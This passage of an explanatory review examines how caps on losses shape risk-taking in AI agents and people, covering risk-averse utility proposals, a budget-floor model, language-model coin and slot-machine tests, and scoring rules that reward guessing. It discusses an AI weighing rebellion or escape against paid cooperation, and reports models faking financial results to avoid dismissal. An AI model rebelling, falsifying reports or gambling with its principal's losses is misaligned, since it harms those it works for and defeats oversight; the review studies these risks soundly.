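| e^x | lower only | accepts | accepts |
| 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | both | accepts | refuses |

A lower bound on utility makes an agent take a terrible gamble. Most proposals to make AI systems cautious rely instead on an upper bound, which makes the agent give up a good gamble to protect what it already has.

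### AI systems that are easy to satisfy

An early version of the idea appears in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. It describes an AI deciding whether to escape or cooperate for a reward. The AI thinks that escaping would give it an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of getting caught and shut down. Suppose it wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, it will prefer that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of everything, but if reaching the maximum would take the whole universe, it will prefer the gamble. Salamon argues that humans could make a deal with an easily satisfied AI, provided it trusts them to keep their promises and isn't too sure of winning.

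Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, turn this into a proposal for training. They recommend a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), here u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility never reaches 1, however rich the AI becomes. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they offer. An AI whose utility was proportional to its resources would want almost the whole universe as payment for cooperating. The CARA agent cooperates if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01w)) is more than 0.5, so an offer of about $394 is enough, which Thornley and MacAskill put at roughly 10 cents a day. No offer is enough if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay.

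Thornley and MacAskill's utility function has no lower bound, but an AI that cares only about its own wealth may still have a limit on how much it can lose. In their example, a failed rebellion leaves the AI with $0 however many people it has hurt, much as bankruptcy does for a firm. The payments it would forfeit restrain the AI, as future profits restrain a firm. If it were certain of receiving $800, it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. If it had no money and no prospect of any, it would rebel however small its chance of success.

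If the AI cares about the wider world, a utility function with no lower bound causes a different problem. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It would give up an almost certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. They warn that a similar AI that valued only human welfare might disobey useful instructions that carried a tiny risk, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They therefore advise against giving an AI this kind of risk aversion if its goal is to maximise welfare. A possible compromise is a utility function that is concave over every outcome the AI could plausibly cause and has a lower bound only far below that range.

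Researchers only partly know whether training can produce such preferences. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make cautious choices between low-stakes gambles, then tested it with astronomically high stakes. After training on worked examples, it chose the safe option about 65% of the time, up from 2.45%. It still passed up the safe option in about a third of cases, and the choices were hypothetical.

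Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained models on a written description of a risk-averse character. This worked much better on Google's Gemma models than on Alibaba's Qwen models, though the largest Gemma model became too cautious on questions designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion. In a sample question, the model has $70,000, and the worst result of either option is losing all of it. Such a question tests whether a model is careful with its own money, but not whether it cares about harm beyond the loss of that money.

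Without such training, newer models seem to be moving towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number for certain. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse. The gamble had no losses, so it cannot show whether any of these models has a utility function with a lower bound.

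### Death as a personal floor

People's losses are also bounded, because a person can die only once. For someone who cares only about their own survival, human extinction is no worse than a fatal car crash. This bound and the curvature of their utility function both affect how much risk from AI they should accept.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI could speed up growth but also cause extinction. Suppose that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, and that society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, and that being dead counts as zero. Another year of AI then brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and an expected loss of 1% of the value of being alive, which is now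 6% of consumption. Society should therefore continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, at which point the gain and the expected loss are equal.

How soon society stops depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, which has no upper bound, society continues for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction while consumption rises about 55-fold. If utility is instead 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, it curves more sharply and can never exceed 7. Society then stops after about four and a half years, having accepted an extinction risk of about 4%, because people near that limit have little reason to risk their lives for more consumption.

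Longer lives are a stronger temptation to take risks than higher consumption. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers whether developing AI far more capable than humans would benefit people alive today, who will all die without some medical breakthrough. He compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and success would give them 1,400. If they maximise expected years of life, they should accept any risk of death up to 97%. If they value years by their square root, the limit is 83%. If they use a bounded utility function such as 1 − e^(−t/40), where t is years of life, the limit is 37%. Bostrom's own models include diminishing value for extra years and still often favour moving quickly.

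Both calculations depend on whose losses count. In the consumption example, changing the curvature of the utility function altered only how long society should continue using AI. But suppose the loss from extinction is twice the value of the lives of the people who die, because extinction also prevents future generations from living. Each year of AI then brings a loss equivalent to 12% of a year's consumption from the start and a gain of only 10%, so society should never begin under either utility function.

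Bostrom acknowledges this limit in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he explains that he set aside the impersonal perspective, which would focus on minimising existential risk, and that other factors matter to the overall decision. A commenter objected that even people alive today usually care about more than their own lifespans, including their children and whether the world continues. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as the correct one, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

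The narrow view may still predict what some people will do, even if it is poor ethics. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. On this reasoning, an AI executive who expects to die in ten years has less to lose from a catastrophe than one who expects to live another fifty, and so has more reason to hurry.

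## A formal model of agents that stop when their budget runs out

The agents in the previous section had a floor because of their preferences. An agent can also get one from the rules of its task, even if its designers ask it only to maximise total reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues model an agent that adds its rewards to a budget and must stop for good when the budget runs out. Depending on the agent's position, this rule can make it gamble or make it more cautious than its designers would like.

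### The budget and the value equation

The task lasts for a fixed number of rounds (the horizon). In each round the agent picks an action, which leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Each outcome has a reward R, which may be negative and is added to the agent's budget, b. If a loss equals or exceeds the budget, the budget goes to zero and the agent earns nothing in later rounds. The agent can't lose more than its budget, so the reward it actually receives is max(−b, R). The most it can lose grows and shrinks with its budget, much as it does for a firm.

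The set-up extends a problem that Riou, Honda and Sugiyama studied in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), in which an agent has to learn the odds by trial and error without going broke. They proved that no strategy can come reasonably close to the best possible one in every such problem. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the odds, which lets them calculate exactly what it should do.

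Let v_t(b) be the total reward that the agent can expect from round t onwards if its budget is b. Then

v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) v_{t+1}(b′)

where E is the average over possible outcomes, P(b′) is the probability that the next budget is b′, and the sum covers only budgets above zero. The first term is this round's reward with losses cut off at the floor. It favours risk, because the agent gets all of a gain and only part of a large loss. The second term is what the agent expects to earn later if it survives, and it favours safety. Future profits restrain the owners of a firm in the same way.

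### The assistant's last answer

The AI assistant from the first section illustrates the effect of the first term alone. Its budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation when it reaches zero. The assistant can give a moderate answer, which has a true average score of 7, or an extreme, very detailed one, which has a true average score of 4.5. It can also ask the user for more detail, which always scores 1.

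With 10 points and one round left, the assistant loses 10 points if the outcome is bad, whichever answer it gave. The extreme answer therefore has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, compared with 8 for the moderate one. The extreme answer also has the higher expected value in the last round at any other budget below 50. At 50, the assistant can lose enough that both answers have an expected value of 7, and above 50 it prefers the moderate one.

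Adding rounds doesn't immediately make the assistant prefer the moderate answer again. If it has 20 points or fewer, a bad outcome from either answer ends the conversation, and the extreme answer has a bad outcome half as often. The survival term then also favours the extreme answer over the moderate one, and asking for detail is the only safer option. An agent that maximises its chance of surviving avoids whatever is most likely to end its run, which may not be what does the most harm.

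### The coin game

A second example shows how the balance changes with the number of rounds. A player starts with $1 and chooses a coin in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so its average payoff is zero, and a player who had to pay every loss in full would never choose it. In the model, a player who goes broke stops playing and owes nothing.

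Backward induction solves the model by starting with the last round and using each round's result to solve the one before it. In the last round, a player with a budget b of $10 or less finishes with b + 1 after choosing silver. Choosing gold leaves the player with either b + 10 or nothing, an average of 0.5b + 5, so gold is better on average if b is below $8.

With two rounds left, a player with $2 can expect to finish with $6.50 whichever coin comes first. A player with $11 can expect $13 from choosing silver twice, but $13.75 from choosing gold first. A win on gold takes the player to $21, and then to $22 with silver, while a loss leaves $1 and a second gold toss, after which the player can expect to have $5.50.

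In the first round of three, silver leads to $2 with two rounds left, which is worth $6.50. Gold leads to $11 half the time and to nothing otherwise. Having $11 with two rounds left is worth $13.75, so choosing gold is worth half of that, or $6.875. The best plan therefore starts with gold, although a player who follows it has a 62.5% chance of finishing with nothing.

The same calculation for longer games gives these averages for a player who starts with $1 and plays the later rounds as well as possible.

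| Rounds | Final money if gold comes first ($) | Final money if silver comes first ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.500 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 6.000 | 6.000 |
| 3 | 6.875 | 6.500 |
| 4 | 7.250 | 7.250 |
| 5 | 7.719 | 7.625 |
| 6 | 8.063 | 8.063 |
| 7 | 8.500 | 8.500 |
| 8 | 9.000 | 9.000 |
| 9 | 9.500 | 10.000 |
| 10 | 10.000 | 11.000 |

Gold is strictly the better first choice only in games of one, three or five rounds, and silver is better from nine rounds on. In the value equation, the first toss of gold adds $4.50 on average however long the game is, because the player wins $10 or loses only $1, while silver adds $1. But a player who starts with gold has a 50% chance of forfeiting every later round. In a ten-round game, the later rounds are worth $9 after silver and $4.50 on average after gold.

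A longer game may only postpone the gamble. In a game of twelve rounds, the best plan is to choose silver ten times and then switch to gold. The player has $11 at the switch, with two rounds left.

### When the agent gambles and when it plays safe

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these patterns for a perfectly rational agent. If its budget is large enough, the agent ignores the floor and picks the action with the highest true average. The budget is large enough if it exceeds the largest possible one-round loss multiplied by the number of rounds left, because then no run of bad luck could use it up. For the assistant at the start of a ten-round conversation, this means more than 1,000 points, though a smaller budget is often enough.

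An agent with a low budget and a long horizon puts survival first. It will choose the action most likely to get it through the next round if

extra chance of survival ≥ (reward given up now + gap between best and worst future values) / best future value

where the future values are what the agent could expect from the remaining rounds at different budgets. In the ten-round coin game, silver raises the chance of surviving the first round by 50 percentage points and gives up at most $3.50. The other nine rounds are worth between $9 and $9.75, depending on the budget. The right-hand side is (3.5 + 0.75)/9.75, or 44%, so the agent plays safe. With eight rounds in total it is 55%, and the condition fails. It first holds at nine rounds, just where silver pulls ahead in the table. As the horizon grows, the future is worth more and more while the gap between good and bad budgets usually grows more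 slowly, so a small gain in safety becomes enough. A similar theorem covers the chance of surviving to the very end.

When its budget is low near the end, the agent picks the action whose average reward is highest when every bad outcome counts as zero. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this risk-seeking, though economists usually define that term by the shape of the utility function. Their theorem guarantees this choice in the last round only if that action leads the others on this measure by at least the budget. The guarantee is very conservative. In the coin game it covers budgets up to $4, but the agent gambles with anything below $8. For the assistant it covers budgets up to half a point, but the extreme answer is best for budgets up to 50 points.

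### Losses that fall on the principal

An agent's floor may not protect its principal, the person or company it works for. In the three-round coin game, the agent's best plan earns it $6.875 on average. A principal who has to pay the $9 debt whenever the agent goes broke ends up with $1.25 on average, whereas choosing silver three times would have produced $4.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider a principal who bears the whole loss. But limited liability also caps a company's losses, and if its cap is close to the agent's, the gamble may suit the company too. Its creditors or the public then bear the losses beyond that cap.

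Increasing the penalty for the disaster has no effect once the penalty exceeds the assistant's remaining points. If the designers changed the extreme answer's worst score from −100 to −1 million, an assistant with 10 points would still lose only 10.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a principal can rule out a dangerous outcome by rewarding a safe action, if the agent has one that shares no outcomes with the risky action. The principal adds a bonus to the safe action's outcomes until the agent prefers it. In the last round, when the assistant has 10 points, asking for detail is worth 1 to it and the extreme answer 9, so any bonus above 8 for a neutral user is enough. But the user then gets a question with a true value of 1 instead of an answer with a true average value of 4.5. The principal gains from the swap only if the true loss from the disaster is more than 170, not the 100 in the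 example.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues add that if the assistant couldn't ask for detail, the principal would be unable to rule out the extreme answer at low budgets. This seems too strong, because only the moderate answer can leave the user mildly dissatisfied, and a bonus of more than 20 for that outcome would make the moderate answer best in the last round. But this bonus would also reward the assistant for leaving users dissatisfied, which the principal doesn't want.

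A designer who controls the whole reward signal could more simply record the final loss in full. The model excludes this option because the budget in it can never fall below zero. That assumption fits an agent trading from a real account better than it fits an agent in training, whose designers can let its score go negative.

The agent may also plan over fewer rounds than its principal cares about, perhaps because longer plans take more computation. Lengthening the agent's horizon then makes it safer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds it needs is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the difference in survival chances between the safe and the risky action.

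The assistant avoids the extreme answer only when the horizon is very long. With 10 points, it can reach 20 by asking for detail ten times or by giving one extreme answer. The extreme answer saves nine rounds, which the assistant could later use for moderate answers worth about 7 points each, or 63 in total, but it carries a 5% risk of losing the rest of the conversation. The expected loss from that risk exceeds 63 points only if at least about 180 rounds remain. This rough figure fits the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, in which the extreme answer disappears at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. In the coin game, a horizon of nine rounds is enough because the gamble ends the run half the time.

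Longer horizons therefore help least when disasters are rare, which is also when people are most likely to overlook the danger. Longer horizons also make the agent protect only its own future.

### Five language models play the coin game

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on the coin game. In the prompt, they described the player as rational and keen to maximise expected returns, and asked only for the first choice. Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3), and two were not (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

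| Game and instruction | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds, take as long as needed | all gold | both silver |
| 3 rounds, answer fast | all silver | not reported |
| 10 rounds, take as long as needed | all silver | both silver |

These choices match the theory if models need time to reason before they can find and use a floor. But each condition had one prompt, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues print a single answer from each model, thirteen in all. They present the test as an illustration, not statistical evidence.

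The models' printed answers support the theory less well than their choices do. In the three-round game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct values for gold and silver. Claude chose gold "after careful calculation" but showed no calculation, and it described the losing player as having −$9. The two models without extended reasoning also counted the full loss, as did Claude when told to answer fast. The prompt did not specify whether a broke player owed the remaining $9. If the player does owe it, silver is correct in a game of any length, so some of the models that chose silver may have reasoned correctly from that assumption.

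The ten-round answers are even weaker evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro valued a first toss of gold at 4.5 because it subtracted the whole $10 loss, but with the floor the value is 9, against 10 for silver. Gemini made the same mistake about the last round and concluded that silver is always best, which would have been wrong for the three-round game it had just solved correctly. Claude put the gold coin's expected value at $0, which also ignores the floor, and o3 gave no calculation. The models' switch to silver therefore doesn't show that they weighed the floor against the value of surviving.

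The test suggests that two models from 2025 could spot a floor and exploit it when asked to maximise returns, even with only about 6% to gain. It provides little evidence about what a model would do without that instruction.

### Newer models and other survival tests

The formal agent maximises expected value perfectly, and newer language models may be closer to that ideal. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the models of 2026 behave more consistently than older ones because they are more likely to choose by expected value. Many of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, treated realistic scenarios as purely numerical gambles and took surprisingly little account of legal or moral constraints, though Claude Opus 5 paid more attention to context. We should expect an agent that looks only at the numbers to exploit a floor on its losses if it finds one.

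However, choosing well between two gambles is easier than planning over many rounds. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that in earlier studies of strategic games, strong reasoning ability did not reliably produce rational play. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), eleven models managed the finances of a simulated company, and only 16% of the runs lasted to the end. Human experts survived every time and scored nearly twice as much as the best model. A model that goes broke in such a test may have planned badly, so bankruptcies alone are not evidence of deliberate gambling.

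Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested low budgets more directly in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had six models play Texas Hold'em and cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100 while the others kept theirs. Most models entered fewer hands when short of chips. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. The researchers found no general "last-stand" response.

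This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, which predicts that agents with low budgets gamble only near the end and are cautious when the horizon is long. The models received only the current state of the game, which didn't include the number of hands remaining. Poker also limits gains along with losses. A player with 100 chips can win no more than 100 from each opponent, and going broke doesn't leave anyone else with an unpaid loss.

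Real agents can also respond to the threat of termination by falsifying their results, which the formal agent cannot do. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested four models in the role of a company's financial manager and told them that consecutive losses would lead to dismissal. All four reported accurate results for the first two simulated years, but in the third year three of them faked their figures in 40% to 60% of runs. The formal agent can only choose among gambles, and its budget always reflects the actual outcomes. An agent that can falsify its results may keep operating after its real budget has run out, while its principal's losses continue to grow.

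## Experiments on AI models trained or tested without full penalties for failure

Many AI systems can score no lower than zero when they fail. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore loses no more by answering wrongly than by declining to answer, however much the wrong answer might harm a user who relied on it. Researchers can change this scoring rule while keeping everything else the same, so these experiments provide some of the best evidence on whether limiting losses makes real AI systems take more risks.

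### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who bluff in exams. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. The paper argues that this is one reason models hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

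"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the examiner wants, and stating the rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, it scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) A model that is 75% sure can then expect 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, the same as for "I don't know". At 80% it can expect 0.2 points, and at 60% it can expect to lose 0.6.

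OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table below apply two scoring rules to the post's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |
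| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 3 points, both models score worse than one that always answers "I don't know". But the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show why o4-mini guesses so much. Finding the cause would take an experiment that trains the same model under different scoring rules.

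### Training the same model under different penalties

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, ran such an experiment with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that score well. Their two-level rule gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", while their three-level rule gave "I don't know" a score of 0. The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory.

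| Training | Qwen 7B: right | wrong | no answer | Llama 8B: right | wrong | no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-level rule | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-level rule | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-level rule punished wrong answers, but it punished declining to answer equally, so both models still learned to guess. The incentive to guess depends on how much worse failure is than the safe alternative. Like the owners of an insolvent firm, a model that didn't know the answer had nothing to lose by taking a risk.

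The two-level rule did not always increase errors. When the models could consult retrieved documents, Llama's share of wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 47.7%, because it answered correctly much more often after the training. Qwen's share rose from 46.5% to 50.1%. The three-level rule brought both below 19%.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for wrong answers. They trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. When trained without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined to answer. With penalties of 1 to 5 points, it got fewer than 2% wrong and declined far more of the hard puzzles than of the easy ones. Under a scoring rule that deducted 20 points for each error, the model trained without a penalty averaged −2.36 points a puzzle, and one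 trained with a penalty of 10 averaged +0.56.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a larger Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems. A penalty of 1 point cut its wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while its right answers fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%. With a penalty of 10, 2.75% of its answers were wrong, but it declined about a third of the problems. In the logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model so cautious that it stopped answering altogether.

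Later studies suggest that milder changes can also work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for agents that search for information, in which the reward for declining a question increases as the agent becomes less likely to answer it correctly.

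These experiments are good evidence that the scoring rule affects how much a model guesses, but the rule isn't the only cause of wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues show that models would make errors even if they learned from error-free text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appeared only once, a model could be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, Qwen was wrong 61.4% of the time before the extra training, and the two-level rule raised that by about nine percentage points.

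### Telling a model about the penalty

Stating a penalty in the prompt has much less effect than training with one. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and asked them to maximise their expected score on mathematics, medical and science questions. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and larger penalties made little difference.

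Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override a habit of answering learned in training. Poor calibration (a mismatch between confidence and accuracy) may explain part of the result, because a model that was wrongly confident in every answer would behave the same way. But poor calibration probably doesn't explain everything, because the models sometimes reasoned about their uncertainty and still answered.

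On either explanation, these models differ from the perfectly rational agent in the previous section. Their guessing seems to reflect how they were scored in training more than the current stakes. If so, a floor on rewards in training matters more than one that applies only when the model is in use, such as the limit that the deploying company's assets place on its losses.

This may change as models improve. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train a single model to follow whatever confidence target the user states. Mohamadi and colleagues had tried something similar, but their model responded only weakly, though in the right direction. A model that adjusts well to stated stakes would be safer when they are stated accurately, but it might also be quicker to exploit a limit on its losses.

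### Penalties that ignore the size of the harm

A fixed penalty also caps how much a model can lose from an error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't distinguish between errors of different magnitudes, so a model loses the same 3 points for a wrong birthday as for a wrong drug dose. Suppose the wrong dose does 1,000 times as much harm as the right one does good. The model should then answer only if it is more than 99.9% sure, but with a penalty of 3 points it will answer when it is 76% sure.

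Reward clipping, which cuts off rewards above or below set limits, had the same drawback in early game-playing agents. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games in the 2010s, counted every gain in points as +1 and every loss as −1. This let its designers use the same learning settings for games with very different scores. But in Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet worth 10 points and a ghost worth at least 200 both counted as +1, so the program was not trained to prefer the ghost. In the gamble from the first section, which gains 1 with 95% probability and loses 1,000 with 5%, clipping would count the loss as −1. The expected value would then appear to be 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90 instead of −49.05.

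Clipping can make an agent more or less willing to take risks. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) applies a curve to the gap between the reward an agent expected and the one it received. As with utility functions, a concave curve makes the agent risk-averse, and a convex one, which gets steeper, makes it risk-seeking. By the same logic, cutting off large losses encourages risk-taking, and cutting off large gains encourages caution. DQN's designers cut off both, and few Atari games take away many points at once, so DQN's record provides little evidence of how clipped losses affect an agent.

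Penalties in proportion to the harm might not solve the problem, because a model can learn from a penalty only if the penalized outcome occurs in training. If one answer in a million leads to disaster, a training run that scores 100,000 answers has about a 90% chance of including no disasters. The experiments on wrong answers included many failures, each of which did little harm. It is an inference that training on such failures would also make a model careful about rare catastrophes, or that training without penalties would make it reckless about them.

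### Scoring only the best attempt

Some training does not penalise a model's failed attempts at a problem as long as one attempt succeeds. In coding and mathematics, developers often let a model try a problem several times and use an automatic checker to find an answer that works. They can train the model to maximise pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, pass@8 is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

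Counting only the best attempt does little harm if a failed attempt only wastes computer time. An early version of the method ran in a simulator that could be reset, according to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026). The method would be dangerous if each attempt had real consequences. If an agent takes the first section's gamble eight times and only the best result counts, it will almost certainly score +1, but the eight gambles together lose 392 on average.

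*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a simple example of how this scoring changes an agent's choices. An agent aims at a point on a line, and its attempts scatter around that point with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward increases along the line until position 1 and is zero beyond it. With one attempt, the agent does best to aim at about 0.86, and about 8% of attempts land beyond 1. If only the best of eight attempts counts, the best aim is about 0.97, and more than a third land beyond 1. Walder and Karkhanis describe the best policy for larger k as "more risk tolerant".

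They also trained a Llama model on mathematics problems to maximise its best result in eight attempts. It solved 59.0% of problems at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), compared with 55.4% after ordinary training, but its single-attempt accuracy was 48.6% instead of 51.2%. They found that reducing k, the number of attempts, during training could improve both figures.

The drop in single-attempt accuracy doesn't show that the model came to prefer risk. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) points out that if answers are simply right or wrong, anything that improves pass@k on a question also improves single-attempt accuracy on it. The conflict arises between questions, because pass@k training weights each question by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the chance of solving it in one attempt. For k = 8, the weight is 3.8 for a question the model solves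 10% of the time and almost zero for one it solves 90% of the time. Learning to solve the hard questions can then make the model worse at the easy ones. The cliff example is different because its rewards come in degrees, so a single attempt can accept a greater chance of failure in exchange for a larger reward if it succeeds.

Even explicitly risk-seeking training does not necessarily make a model less accurate. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train models to maximise (1/β) ln E[e^(βr)], where r is the reward and E is the average over attempts. This quantity is close to the average reward when β is near zero and approaches the best possible reward as β grows. With β at 4, a 10% chance of a reward of 1 is worth 0.46 instead of 0.1. On six mathematics benchmarks, this training improved pass@k (the chance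 that at least one of k attempts is correct) and kept or improved single-attempt accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues explain this with a small test in which an agent chooses among 100 options. The agent starts out strongly favouring an option worth 0.6, while the best is worth 1. Ordinary training left it stuck on the 0.6 option, but with β at 4 or more it found the best one. Seeking risk during training can therefore be a way to explore, and may make the finished model more reliable.

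### Language models at a slot machine

Other experiments give a language model money and let it gamble. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues gave six models $100 each and a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time. Every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average, so the best strategy was to stop at once. In half the games, the model could only bet $10 at a time, and in the other half it could choose any bet from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each type, under 32 different prompts.

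| Model | Bankruptcies with $10 bets | Bankruptcies with free choice of bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Part of this gap is mechanical, because a player with $100 must lose at least ten times to go broke on $10 bets. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another test with three of the models, in which the fixed bet was as large as the biggest bet the other group could choose. Letting the models choose their bets still raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 to 45 percentage points. The main cause seems to be the chance to choose again after a loss. Llama went broke in 5% of games when it had to keep its first bet, but in 85% when it could change the bet every round.

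A floor on losses can't explain these bankruptcies. The models bet only money they had, so no balance fell below zero and nobody else had to cover their losses. Unlike the gold coin in the previous section, the slot machine lost the player money on average even with the floor, so an agent that maximised its expected balance would never have played.

A more likely explanation is that the models were imitating human gamblers. They often wrote about recovering their losses, and Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned that "even occasional wins can quickly recover losses". Lee and colleagues tested a narrow form of imitation by including in the prompt an example of a player who kept raising the bets. Models shown this example went bankrupt clearly more often than models shown a cautious player in only one of six comparisons (52% against 21%, for Gemini). But this doesn't test whether the models learned to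 chase losses from the text they were trained on.

The wording of the prompt also had large effects. In a second game, with a choice of losing investments, asking the models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. When Lee and colleagues told five models in another slot-machine test that the game lost money on average and that stopping immediately was best, the average gap between free and fixed betting fell from 22 percentage points to 8. Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of games with free betting, so poor reasoning or a failure to act on sound reasoning must be part of the explanation. All six models were small or are now old. The newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested choose more consistently by expected value, so they should be more likely to stop playing.

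A better test of whether models exploit a floor on their losses would keep the gamble the same and change only who pays when a loss exceeds the model's balance. Lee and colleagues varied the bets, goals and wording, but not who pays the excess. An agent that exploits its floor would gamble more if its employer or a stranger had to cover the excess, while a model that imitates human gamblers might bet about the same whoever paid.

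## Field records and laboratory games: do firms and people gamble when losses are capped?

Changes in the law can sometimes be used almost like an experiment to test whether companies take more risk when their losses are capped. A legislature or court changes who pays for a loss, while the oil wells, chemical plants or banks stay much the same. Economists can then compare the affected firms with similar firms that were not affected.

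### Oil wells in Texas

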